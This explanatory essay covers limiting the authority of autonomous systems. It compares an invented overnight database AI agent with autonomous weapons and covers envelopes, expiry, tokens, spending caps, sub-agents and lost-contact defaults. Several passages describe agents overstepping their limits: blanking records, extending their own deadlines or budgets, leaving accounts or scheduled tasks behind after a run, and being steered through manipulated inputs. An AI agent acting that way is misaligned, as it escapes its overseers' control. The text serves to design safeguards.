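$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) = \epsilon(a) = \pi(a) = \iota(a) = 1\}$$

Here $D$ is the envelope, and $A$ contains every action available at that moment. Each test applies the written specification of the task and gives 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, so an action must pass all four:

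- The semantic test, $\sigma$, asks whether the action belongs to the task that the principal set.
- The evidentiary test, $\epsilon$, asks whether it rests on admissible and current information.
- The procedural test, $\pi$, asks whether the agent is using a permitted method.
- The institutional test, $\iota$, asks whether the agent has the authority to do it.

The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and passes the decision to a person or does nothing outside it. The formula gives the boundary no width, so a designer has to choose one, for instance by requiring the agent to ask about any fare increase between 180 and 200.

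Software can rarely be certain that an action passes. The probabilistic version therefore sets a confidence threshold:

$$D_{\alpha} = \{a \in A : p(a) \ge \alpha(R(a))\}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the action passes all four tests, given the specification and the history so far. $R(a)$ is the severity of the action, and $\alpha$ is the threshold, which never falls as severity rises.

This is stricter than it looks because it uses the joint probability of passing all four tests. If the tests are independent and an action has a 97% chance of passing each one, it has only about an 89% chance of passing all four. Even a high threshold lets some errors through. If each of the database agent's 2,000 actions only just met a 99% threshold, about 20 would be unauthorised.

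Those figures also depend on accurate probabilities, and the definition doesn't provide a way to estimate them. A language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute because it is only weakly related to the model's reliability. Armesto and Kolb, who are executives at a software company that builds related tools, present the envelope as a research agenda and report no experiment. For now, the envelope is useful because it makes designers write down what they would otherwise leave vague.

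### Five actions of the database agent

Suppose the engineer sets a threshold of 0.90 for changes that are easy to undo, 0.97 for merging records, and 0.999 for permanent deletions and messages to customers. The probabilities below are invented too.

| Action | Main doubt | Probability of passing | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat an address and keep the original | Little doubt | 0.98 | 0.90 | Act |
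| Merge two records with the same name, email and date of birth | Evidentiary | 0.98 | 0.97 | Act |
| Merge two records with the same name and street address but no dates of birth | Evidentiary | 0.70 | 0.97 | Leave for the engineer |
| Permanently delete customers with no orders for seven years | Semantic and institutional | 0.95 | 0.999 | Leave for the engineer |
| Email customers to ask which address is current | Institutional | Near 0 | 0.999 | Draft, but do not send |

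The third action could combine the records of a father and son. More evidence would help, so the agent might search old orders for a date of birth and then try again. The engineer never had the authority to let an agent write to customers, so neither more evidence nor a more capable model would resolve the problem with the email.

The engineer probably wanted the deletion, and a probability of 0.95 would be enough for reformatting an address. But "obsolete" is vague, and the company may be legally required to keep some of the records. The agent could instead move them to an archive from which the engineer can restore them in the morning. Archiving is less severe and has a threshold of 0.90, so the agent can finish most of the useful work overnight. Splitting a risky action into a reversible part and an irreversible part will often be more useful than refining the probabilities.

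Checking actions separately can miss their combined effect, as Oktenli warned, so Armesto and Kolb add a test for the whole sequence. For example, a company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. A sequence test could stop the database agent's run if the agent merges far more records than the engineer expected.

### What a list can't foresee

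The main objection to granting authority in advance is that nobody can list every harmful action beforehand, and permitted actions can produce a forbidden result. Suppose an agent may edit records but not delete them. If asked to remove obsolete data, it could blank every field in an old record. The record would still exist, but the customer's details would be gone, and every edit would have been permitted. The agent could do this without bad intent if it misinterpreted its instructions.

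Weapons have the same weakness. An enemy could put an air-defence radar on the roof of a hospital. The radar would be inside the box, transmitting within the two hours, and its signal would match the munition's library, but the munition cannot recognise a hospital. The commander's forecast would be wrong, and no one could correct it.

In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) describes how attackers can exploit this gap without breaking into the agent, by manipulating the information that triggers its permitted actions. For example, a security agent ordered to reduce the number of alerts may suppress noisy signals that matter. The harm is then "formally authorized by the system's permissions" but contrary to what the organisation wanted.

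Default-deny resolves the first half of the objection. If the company connects a new payment tool at midnight, the agent can't use it, because nobody has approved it. The engineer only has to list what the job requires, not imagine every danger. But with a short list, the agent stops more often for harmless actions, and frequent requests lead people to approve without reading or to switch the checks off. Armesto and Kolb therefore want evaluations to measure unauthorised actions and unnecessary requests together, since an agent that asks about everything is safe but useless.

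Default-deny wouldn't prevent the blanked records, because editing is on the list of permitted actions. Dykstra proposes that permissions also narrow as evidence becomes thinner or assumptions less certain. Accountable people would set these rules beforehand, and the agent couldn't change them while running. For instance, a security agent might be allowed to block suspicious traffic temporarily but need an operator's confirmation to make the block permanent.

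For the database, the engineer could allow merges only while at least 95% of the records in a batch have a date of birth. At 2 a.m. the agent reaches records from a company that the firm recently bought, and most of the dates are missing. The agent may then flag duplicates but no longer merge them. Dykstra suggests testing such rules by changing a system's data or settings and measuring how long the system takes to recognise that an earlier approval no longer holds. The rule would be too slow if the agent merged 300 records before it took effect.

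An air-defence commander narrows units' authority to fire by switching them from weapons free to weapons tight when the air picture becomes confused, but this requires a working radio. A munition that is out of contact needs built-in limits on its authority, such as a rule against attacking when jamming prevents it from telling one type of radar from another.

Narrowing protects the father and son better than it protects the blanked records. The agent may have excellent evidence that a record is old and still be wrong to blank it. The engineer could forbid edits that leave a record without a name and contact details, but only after thinking of the problem. A more general safeguard is to have the agent write down, before the engineer goes to bed, how it intends to carry out each type of change. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than permission requests, so the engineer is more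 likely to object to "remove obsolete data by blanking all fields" in a plan that evening than to one of 2,000 such edits during the night.

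## Limits of time, area and number

An agent that has misunderstood a permitted action can repeat the mistake until something stops it. Armed forces have the same problem with weapons they can't call back. One of their oldest remedies is expiry, which ends a weapon's authority at a preset time, place or count. Expiry works even if nobody is awake, in contact or aware that anything has gone wrong.

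### Mines that expire

A naval contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many mines drifted into waters that fishermen and traders used. China, which was neutral, told the Hague Peace Conference of 1907 that mines from that war had killed 500 to 600 of its people.

The conference responded with Hague Convention VIII, which forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Mines that lasted an hour could protect a fleeing warship from its pursuers without endangering fishing boats the next day. The convention limits anchored mines by place instead of time, requiring them to become harmless as soon as they break loose. It limits torpedoes to one attempt, requiring them to become harmless once they have missed.

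The time limit for a drifting mine starts when human control ends. An AI agent could have a similar limit, counted from the last time a person checked its work. The convention left a large gap, because an anchored mine could stay live at its mooring for years. Governments promised only to do their utmost to make their mines harmless within a limited time.

Ninety years later, Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty, set much more exact rules for land mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. Nobody knows exactly where each of these mines lands, so a time limit matters more than it does for a mine that a soldier buries and marks on a map. No more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines scattered this way may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than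 one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an aircraft scatters 1,000 such mines and all of them arm. At least 900 must have blown themselves up by day 30. If 100 remain, the back-up must have disabled at least 99 of them by day 120. The back-up typically relies on the battery going flat, which disables a mine that needs electricity to fire without any part having to act at the right moment.

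Field results have been worse than armies and manufacturers promised. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported on the 1991 Gulf War, in which US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon put the failure rate at about one in 10,000, which would have left about a dozen mines, but a contractor reported finding well over a thousand in a single sector of Kuwait. Some of those may never have armed, and the count is far below 10% of the total, the failure rate that the treaty later allowed, so it is stronger evidence against the Pentagon's figure than against the treaty's standard.

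Norwegian People's Aid, an organisation that clears mines, found a similar gap for the M85, a cluster bomblet with a self-destruct fuse that Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006. The claimed failure rate was below 1%, but the organisation's 2007 study put the rate in the field at about 10%, or about 100 bomblets left on the ground for every 1,000 fired.

More than 150 states have gone further and joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. An expired mine that didn't explode looks just like a live one, so a farmer can't use the field until somebody has cleared it. Expiry also has no effect on whom a weapon harms while it is active, so a mine with a perfect timer can still injure a child on the first day.

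### The US rule on time and area

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, but it applies the same idea to weapons that move and search. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 version, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that it limited only the time in which a weapon had to complete its engagements. The 2023 version added a limit on geographic area and allowed for other limits. A time limit alone still lets a flying weapon travel far. At 150 kilometres an hour, the hypothetical radar munition could be 300 kilometres from its launch point after two hours.

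The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 text requires a weapon that can't finish within its limits to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The radar munition has to stop because it has no link for receiving input, while the database agent could either stop or get operator input.

Scharre reads the rule as meaning that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. He is right, but the rule sets no numerical limits. The time and area must be consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator, so the rule would allow a week-long search of a whole province if they intended one, though other rules could forbid it. Scharre also notes that the drafters softened the standard of proof. Testing and training previously had to "ensure" that weapons met the requirements, and now have to "provide sufficient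 confidence" that they do.

### The international talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, has asked for stricter limits since May 2021, when it urged governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended that governments limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and allow use only in situations without civilians. It also asked for human supervisors who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

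The ICRC linked these limits to human judgment about a specific attack. A commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A careful officer can predict fairly well who will be in a small area during a two-hour period, but an officer who approves a weapon's use for a month across a whole region is approving attacks in circumstances that nobody has yet seen. In August 2026 the ICRC published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026).

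Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the CCW for more than a decade, first in informal meetings and later in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's 2023 report called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. Under the group's more detailed draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states should keep the effects of these weapons predictable and controllable by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The Pentagon's rule doesn't mention a limit on the number of engagements.

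On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough, but several delegations regretted what the group had removed to reach consensus. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the ICRC's response at the preparatory meeting the following week. The ICRC welcomed the report's statement that humans must retain control and judgment, but complained that the report repeats general principles and lacks the specific operational guidance that developers and users need. Developers therefore still have no international guidance on how many hours or square kilometres are too many.

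Norway mentioned that the final text left out a requirement the group had discussed, that humans authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or target parameters. This omission matters even more for expiry, because the original limits mean little if a weapon can extend its own deadline or enlarge its own area. A budget limit likewise means little if an AI agent can edit its own budget.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the CCW works by consensus and that the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

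Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2 a.m. on the last night the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 the verb was "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold wanted a treaty and criticises the outcome, but Jurist's report agrees on the main facts. For now, national policy and each commander's duties under the general law of war set the limits on how long and over what area autonomous weapons may operate. These weapons have no numerical standard like the one for scattered mines, perhaps because an engineer can test how often a timer fails, while a reasonable search area depends on who is living in it.

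### Why a smaller box is safer

A limit reduces the number of chances to make a mistake. If a system makes $n$ decisions and each has a probability $p$ of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful decision is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose the radar munition's box holds four emitters that are not targets, such as a weather radar and the radars of three ships. For each one, there is a 5% chance that the munition will mistake it for an air-defence radar. The chance of getting all four right is $0.95^4$, or 81.5%, so the risk of a mistake is 18.5%. If the commander halves the area and only two of the emitters are inside, the risk falls to 9.8%. (The munition has one warhead and dives at the first signal it accepts, so these figures assume that it hears the other emitters before it hears a real target.)

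A time limit helps because the area changes after launch. If the commander knows about four emitters in the original box at launch, and one more ship with a radar sails in every hour, the munition will have met six emitters after two hours, and the risk will be 26.5%. After twelve hours it will have met sixteen, and the risk will be 56%.

The same formula gives worse results for the database agent because the agent makes many more decisions. Suppose each action has only a 0.1% chance of doing harm.

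| Actions | Chance of at least one harmful action | Expected number of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 2 |

An agent that is right 99.9% of the time will therefore probably do some harm during the night. Cutting its actions from 2,000 to 1,000 halves the expected number of harmful actions, but lowers the chance of at least one only from 86% to 63%. At this scale, the expected number is a better guide than the chance of a night without harm. To raise the chance of a harmless night above 90%, the engineer would have to stop the agent after 105 actions.

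These sums assume that mistakes are independent, but one mistake often makes another more likely. If three ships carry the same model of radar, a munition that misidentifies one would probably misidentify the other two. The database agent may apply one mistaken rule about duplicates to every record. In the extreme case, all 2,000 actions depend on one rule that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of bad actions is still two, but the chance of any harm is only 0.1%, and that harm would consist of 2,000 bad actions.

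A limit on actions reduces the number of mistakes if they are independent, and caps the damage if they share a cause. For example, an agent that may merge only 300 records can't wrongly merge 600 pairs. The cap is the more dependable benefit because it holds even if the estimated probabilities are wrong, and nobody knows whether an agent's true error rate is 0.1% or 1%.

### Why hours are not enough for an AI agent

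The radar munition would have limits even if the commander set none. Its fuel limits how long it can fly, its top speed limits how far it can go in that time, and it can attack only once. Because of these physical limits, a commander who sets a time limit also roughly limits the area the munition can reach and the number of attacks it can make.

Software doesn't have these natural limits. The database agent takes 2,000 actions in six hours, but a hundred copies working in parallel could take them in under four minutes. A faster model could also speed up the job with the deadline unchanged. A 5 a.m. deadline therefore only weakly limits what the agent can do before then.

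Counting actions is better but has a loophole, because one command can change a single address or every address in the database. The engineer has to count what the actions affect as well, in records changed, data copied or money spent. These settings would suit the invented case:

| Limit | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. | Leaves three hours for repairs before the offices open |
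| Actions | 2,000 in total, of which 300 may be merges | The engineer can check 300 merges in 2.5 hours at 30 seconds each |
| Money | $50 for running the model, nothing for purchases | A normal night costs much less |
| Data | No more than 5,000 records changed, none copied out of the database | The company can restore that many from its backup before opening |

The limit on merges is the number the engineer can check in the morning. The agent could do far more, but if nobody can review 2,000 merges, finishing them all in one night only postpones the work of finding the bad ones. A company that wants all 2,000 could spread the job over a week and correct any mistaken rule after the first night.

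Low limits also have drawbacks. A job that takes seven nights needs seven starts and seven reviews, and the engineer may begin to approve them without looking, as users of coding agents do with permission requests. A sensible compromise is to start with a low limit and let a person, but not the agent, raise it after each clean review.

### Credentials that expire

An agent can run past a deadline set only in its instructions, since the model may misread it or lose track of it during a long job. To enforce the deadline, the company has to set the agent's access rights to expire at that time.

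A program proves its right to access a database by presenting a credential, such as a password or a short-lived token. A password stays valid until somebody changes it, while a short-lived token is a string of characters that includes an expiry time and a digital signature. If anyone alters the expiry time, the signature no longer matches, and the database rejects the token.

For the database job, the engineer logs in at 11 p.m. and authorises the work until 5 a.m. The company's login server issues a token that lasts 15 minutes and permits only reading and editing customer records. The software that runs the agent requests a new token shortly before the old one expires. The server stops issuing tokens at 5 a.m., but one issued just before then would work until almost 5.15 unless the server shortens it. Once the last token expires, every request fails.

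The engineer could issue one token for the whole six hours, but short-lived tokens make it easier to stop the agent early. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, and don't check with the login server for cancellations, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. After the engineer cancelled its token, the agent could take about 83 more actions if the token lasted 15 minutes, or finish the job if it lasted six hours. Short-lived tokens also limit what a thief can do with a stolen one.

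Automatic renewal can defeat the 15-minute limit. If the server issues new tokens for as long as the software requests them, the agent effectively has permanent access. The server therefore needs a final deadline that the agent can't change. It could also follow the 1907 principle and count from the last human contact, for example by refusing to renew tokens after eight hours without contact from the engineer.

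Expiry also doesn't undo what an agent has already started. Before 5 a.m. it might schedule a clean-up program to run every night, queue 400 emails for the morning, or create a second account with an ordinary password. Like the mines in Kuwait, these would remain after everyone assumed the danger had passed. A careful company would block the agent from creating accounts or scheduled tasks, and would search for leftovers after the run. It would also test expiry in the live system by trying to use an old token, because the record of self-destructing weapons gives little reason to trust a reliability rate that nobody has checked in the field.

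### Spending caps

A spending cap has to be cumulative, because a limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. An agent that may buy software costing up to $100 per item can still spend $5,000 by buying fifty items. It could do this without bad intent, for example by retrying a purchase that appeared to fail.

A spending limit also has to stop the spending, but many budget tools only send a warning. An engineer who is asleep won't see the warning, and billing data can arrive hours late. A prepaid card is better because the bank declines payments once the balance is gone.

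If several agents share a budget, the payment software has to handle requests one at a time and set the money aside before it approves each purchase. Otherwise, if $100 remains and ten agents check the balance at the same moment, each finds enough money for a $100 purchase, and together they spend $1,000. With this method, the software approves the first request and refuses the other nine. The same method works for any limited quantity, including the number of merges or changed records.

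A spending limit also helps contain mistakes unrelated to purchases. Each step of running a model costs money, so an agent stuck in an endless loop will use up its $50 and stop, even if nobody considered loops when setting the other limits.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

Agents can divide a long job among other agents, called sub-agents. The database agent might start ten of them and give each a tenth of the alphabet. If each sub-agent inherits a copy of its parent's limits, the total number of allowed actions grows with every new agent. If each agent may take 2,000 actions and each of the ten sub-agents starts ten more, the resulting 111 agents may take 222,000 actions in total. If each action has a 0.1% risk of causing harm, the expected number of harmful actions rises from 2 to 222, even if every agent stays within its limits.

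Weapons that work in groups have a similar problem. A limit of one attack per drone allows a swarm of fifty to make fifty attacks. Deciding what counts as one weapon can also be difficult. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, the parts that find, confirm and strike a target may change with the circumstances, so people can't necessarily say in advance which combination makes up the autonomous weapon. A limit on the number of engagements has to apply to the whole operation, or it will be easy to exceed without anyone noticing.

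For agents, the remedy is to divide the parent's authority among its sub-agents rather than copy it to each one. A parent allowed 2,000 actions could keep 200 and give 180 to each of its ten sub-agents. If one of them starts a helper, the helper's actions come out of that sub-agent's 180. A sub-agent also shouldn't be able to do anything its parent can't, or continue after its parent's authority has expired. When the engineer stops the parent, all its descendants should stop too.

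Some tokens can enforce part of this without a central server. Google researchers introduced one such design, which they called macaroons, in 2014. The holder can add a restriction, such as "only customers from A to C" or "only until 3 a.m.", before passing the token on. The software computes a new signature from the old signature and the new restriction:

$$s_{k+1} = H(s_k, c_{k+1})$$

Here $s_k$ is the signature after $k$ restrictions, $c_{k+1}$ is the next restriction, and $H$ is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The sub-agent receives only the newest signature and can't recover the earlier one, which it would need to remove the last restriction. The database holds the original secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the signature fits the list of restrictions.

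This reliably narrows what each sub-agent may do and for how long. It can't by itself keep a shared count, because a token doesn't record how many actions other agents have taken. Limits on numbers and money still need a central counter.

The simplest rule would be to forbid sub-agents, and it is probably the right one for reorganising a database, where speed matters little. In other jobs it would be a mistake. A second agent that can only read the records and flags doubtful merges before they happen might make overnight work safer. The authority that the parent passes on is what matters, and a sub-agent that cannot change anything uses up very little of it.

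### Work cut off halfway

The obvious objection to all these limits is that an agent that stops partway through a job may leave things worse than if it had continued. Suppose it is moving the records of 1,000 business customers from an old table to a new one, one at a time, and has moved 600 when its authority ends at 5 a.m. It would have moved the other 400 in another 72 minutes, well before the offices opened. Instead, sales staff arrive at 8 a.m., search the old table and conclude that 600 customers don't exist.

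This problem mostly doesn't arise with weapons. A munition that stops searching leaves the enemy radar working, which may endanger friendly aircraft, but nothing is half done. The objection is serious for agents, and a deadline alone doesn't resolve it.

The best answer is to arrange the work so that an interruption does little damage. The agent can copy all the customers into the new table while the staff keep using the old one. The company switches over in a single step once the copy is complete and checked. If the agent stops after 600 customers, the new table is incomplete, but nobody is relying on it yet. Databases can also treat a group of changes as a transaction, applying either all of them or none. If the agent's access ends partway through a transaction, the database restores the earlier state.

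A database transaction can't undo a sent email, and one that stays open for hours may block other users. The engineer can therefore divide the work into batches and set two deadlines. A batch of 50 customers takes nine minutes, so the agent starts no new batch after 4.50 a.m. and loses its access at 5. The second deadline is a fixed time because an agent could interpret an instruction to finish whatever is in progress as permission to finish the whole migration. If the agent needs extra time for repairs, the engineer can grant a separate credential that lasts 15 minutes and only allows it to undo the current batch.

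Some jobs have no safe stopping point. If an agent's authority expires while it is locking an intruder out of the company's systems, the intruder may still have a way in. For such jobs, the system should alert a person before the authority expires, and that person needs to be someone who will respond. If nobody responds, the agent has to stop or continue according to a default the company chose beforehand, and either may cause harm. A company that can't accept the consequences of either shouldn't start the job when nobody is available to respond.

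## What a system does when contact is lost

A default on lost contact is the behaviour set in advance for when a system can no longer receive or request orders. A system without one still does something. According to CSIS, most drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose the link to their operator. An AI agent whose designer never considered lost contact will usually keep working, because its cycle of requests and results doesn't depend on a person being there.

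The designer first has to decide what counts as losing contact, because a system can't detect that a link is dead, only that nothing has arrived for a while. A drone that reacts after two seconds of silence will turn for home whenever a hill blocks its signal, while one that waits ten minutes will fly that long with nobody in charge. Silence is harder for an AI agent to interpret, because an engineer who hasn't replied for twenty minutes may be asleep, in a meeting or halfway through typing an answer.

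When contact is lost, the system can stop, return to a safe state, finish only what someone has already approved, or continue on its own judgement. These defaults would work as follows in the two invented cases.

| Default | Radar munition | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Crash on empty ground without arming the warhead | Make no more requests |
| Return to a safe state | Fly back to a recovery area, if it can land | Undo the current batch and leave the old table in use |
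| Finish only what somebody has approved | Attack one radar that the commander picked before launch | Complete the merges that the engineer has already checked |
| Continue on its own judgement | Search the box and attack any radar that matches | Carry on with the whole job within its bounds |

Jamming cuts off contact with the munition at launch, so it operates without human input from then on. It only checks whether a signal matches one in its library, because the commander has already set the area and hours of operation.

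### Drones that fly home

Large military drones usually return to a safe state when they lose contact. The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone that pilots often fly by satellite from another continent, loads a lost-link route before take-off and revises it during the flight. If commands stop arriving for a set time, the autopilot follows the route to a holding area, where the drone circles while the crew tries to restore the connection. It doesn't fire in the meantime, because a crew member has to release its weapons.

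The default can fail too. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper over Afghanistan, and the drone flew on towards the border with Tajikistan. An F-15E fighter shot out its engine. The crew regained the link shortly before the crash and steered the drone into a mountain. In August 2010 a Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and should have flown back to its airfield. Because of a software fault, it instead flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

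Crews seldom see a lost-link default run, and it runs only when something else has already gone wrong, so they need to test it by cutting the link on purpose. They also need to keep it up to date, because a route that was safe at take-off may lead through a storm or across a border three hours later. A database agent that falls back on restoring last night's backup has the same problem. The restore is safe at 3 a.m., but by 10 a.m. it would erase every order the sales staff had entered that morning.

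### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers, had to plan for a warning of Soviet attack that might be false. Bombers that waited on the ground for confirmation might not survive. The command therefore planned to launch them on warning and send them to points well outside Soviet territory. There, each crew would turn back unless it received a coded attack order and confirmed that the order was genuine. This procedure became known as fail-safe, and later as positive control.

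Under a recall system, bombers keep going unless a message stops them. A bomber with a faulty receiver therefore attacks and could start a war, whereas under fail-safe it returns home.

Under this rule, jamming might turn back bombers that the President had ordered to attack. The Air Force accepted that risk and added more ways to get the order through, including a command aircraft that it kept airborne around the clock from 1961. It chose the default that guarded against the worse mistake, an attack without an order, and then spent money to make the other mistake less likely.

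An engineer can apply the same rule to permanent deletions. The agent prepares a list of records to delete and leaves them unchanged until it receives approval for that exact list, so the records remain in place if the engineer's phone is off overnight.

### Drones that keep the target they were given

Small attack drones in Ukraine tend to lose their link to the pilot on the final approach to a target. As a drone descends towards a vehicle, hills and buildings come between it and the pilot, and interference from any jammer on the vehicle gets stronger. With terminal guidance, the drone can fly the last few hundred metres without the link. The pilot marks the vehicle on the video picture while the link still works, and software on the drone follows that patch of the image from frame to frame, steering to keep it in the centre. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised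 the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

These drones finish only attacks that a person has approved. The default is easy to defend because impact comes seconds after the pilot's decision, whereas the swarm sent after a tank formation arrives 20 minutes after anyone last saw the tanks. The pilot still can't abort if a civilian walks up to the vehicle, and if smoke hides the vehicle, the software may switch to a similar one nearby.

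### The American clause on lost communications

The Department of Defense made this default a design requirement in its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. Designers had to make sure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The department kept this wording when it amended the directive in 2017, changing only titles and references.

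The sentence is missing from the official 2023 text. Commentators paid the deletion little attention. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and reported that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new one and never in the old, but its review doesn't mention the deletion. Scharre, commenting on the replacement paragraph, notes only that any weapon with an autonomous mode now clearly needs senior review.

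The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, one "intended to only engage" what an operator has selected, still has most of the clause's effect. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, such a weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode intended to function as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to pick new targets once its link drops has such a mode, so senior officials must approve it twice, before formal development and before fielding, unless another of the directive's exemptions applies.

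The outcome was similar in 2012, because the clause only set a condition for avoiding senior review. A weapon that failed it could still go ahead if three senior officials agreed. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

The difference matters when a drone switches targets by accident. The 2023 definition depends on intent, and nobody intends a tracker to jump from a tank to a bus when smoke drifts across the road. Under the 2012 clause, a drone designed without protection against that error broke an explicit requirement, and the obvious test was to cut the link and see what the drone attacked. Testers now have to rely on the general duty to minimise failures, including those caused by jamming. A careful tester would still run the experiment, but a hurried one may skip it because no clause explicitly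 requires it.

Another change in 2023, which may matter more, widened the exemption from senior review for supervised autonomous weapons. The old directive exempted them only if they defended crewed bases or vehicles, with people close enough to shut them down by hand. Scharre explains that the new one also exempts weapons that people supervise over a network, so the armed forces could put a system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. If the network fails, nobody can intervene and the weapon is no longer supervised. The directive doesn't specify what should happen then, beyond the general requirement to stop or seek input when a weapon can't stay within its limits.

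Neither version covers the Central Intelligence Agency, which Human Rights Watch notes has played an active part in the use of armed drones. The White House has ordered a revision, which is the natural place to restore the clause for the armed forces. The new wording should cover both semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that lose contact with their supervisors.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

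The best-known claim that a weapon chose its own targets while out of contact with its operator concerns Kargu-2 drones in Libya. In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting in 2020, when forces of the internationally recognised government pursued retreating troops led by Khalifa Haftar. The panel stated that the drones' programming let them attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

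That description fits several defaults. A Kargu-2 might have followed a vehicle that its operator had marked before the link dropped, as drones now do in Ukraine, or it might have searched for something that looked like a vehicle or a person and attacked it. It would have selected its own target only in the second case. The panel described what the munitions could do, but it didn't describe a particular attack in which one of them selected its own target.

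The manufacturer, STM, replies that a human operator is meant to carry out the strikes, according to Just Security. But STM has an interest in saying so, and a buyer in a civil war may not have used the munition as intended. Neither the panel's wording nor STM's denial is specific enough to establish whether the claim is true. A recording of one attack, showing when the link dropped and when the munition locked on, could have done so.

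The evidence on newer weapons is not much firmer. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. But later in the same paper, arguing for faster American experiments, CSIS says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Weapons that can continue and choose targets without an operator have existed for decades, as the Harpy shows, but how often they have chosen targets in these wars remains uncertain.

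### Letters of last resort

Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carry instructions for a commander who has lost contact with a government that may no longer exist. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the safe on each submarine. The commander may open the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that nobody with authority is left to give orders. The commander reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

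The reported options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to put the submarine under an ally's command, or to let the submarine's commander decide. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, so nobody else learns which option the prime minister chose.

The prime minister has to decide without knowing who will attack, or why. But the letter does put the decision with the person who holds the authority, while that person can still make it. The commander has to judge whether the condition for opening it is true, and acts on personal judgement about retaliation only if the letter says so. An engineer can do something similar on a small scale by writing down, before going to bed, what the agent should do about doubtful duplicates if nobody answers. (Cold War officers whose orders covered such situations less clearly, including those aboard the Soviet submarine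 B-59, come later.)

### When to continue

These defaults look very different, but the choice between continuing and stopping depends on the same few quantities. Let $B$ be the benefit of continuing if the principal would still agree, $H$ the harm of continuing if the principal would now object, and $C$ the cost of stopping. Let $q$ be the probability that the principal would now object. Continuing is worth $(1-q)B - qH$ on average, and stopping is worth $-C$. The system should continue if

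$$(1-q)B - qH > -C$$

which rearranges to

$$q < \frac{B + C}{B + H}$$

Suppose the database agent wants to delete old records permanently. Finishing the job tonight is worth 10, deleting records the company needs is worth −1,000, and leaving them until morning is worth −1. The agent should continue only if $q$, here the probability that the company needs the records, is below 11/1,010, or about 1.1%. Now suppose a warship has lost contact with its headquarters and detects what looks like an incoming missile. Firing correctly is worth 100, shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft is worth −2,000, and holding fire is worth −900. The ship should fire if $q$, now the probability that the target is a friendly or civilian aircraft, is below 1,000/2,100, or about 48%.

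| Decision | $B$ | $H$ | $C$ | Continue if $q$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes records permanently | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Agent moves them to an archive instead | 10 | 20 | 1 | 37% |
| Ship fires at an apparent missile | 100 | 2,000 | 900 | 48% |

All the values are invented, and only their ratios matter. Almost all of the ship's freedom to act comes from the harm that stopping would cause. If holding fire caused no harm, the ship's threshold would fall from 48% to about 5%. For the agent, the harm from stopping hardly affects the threshold, but making the action reversible raises it more than thirtyfold, so archiving the records helps more than refining the probabilities.

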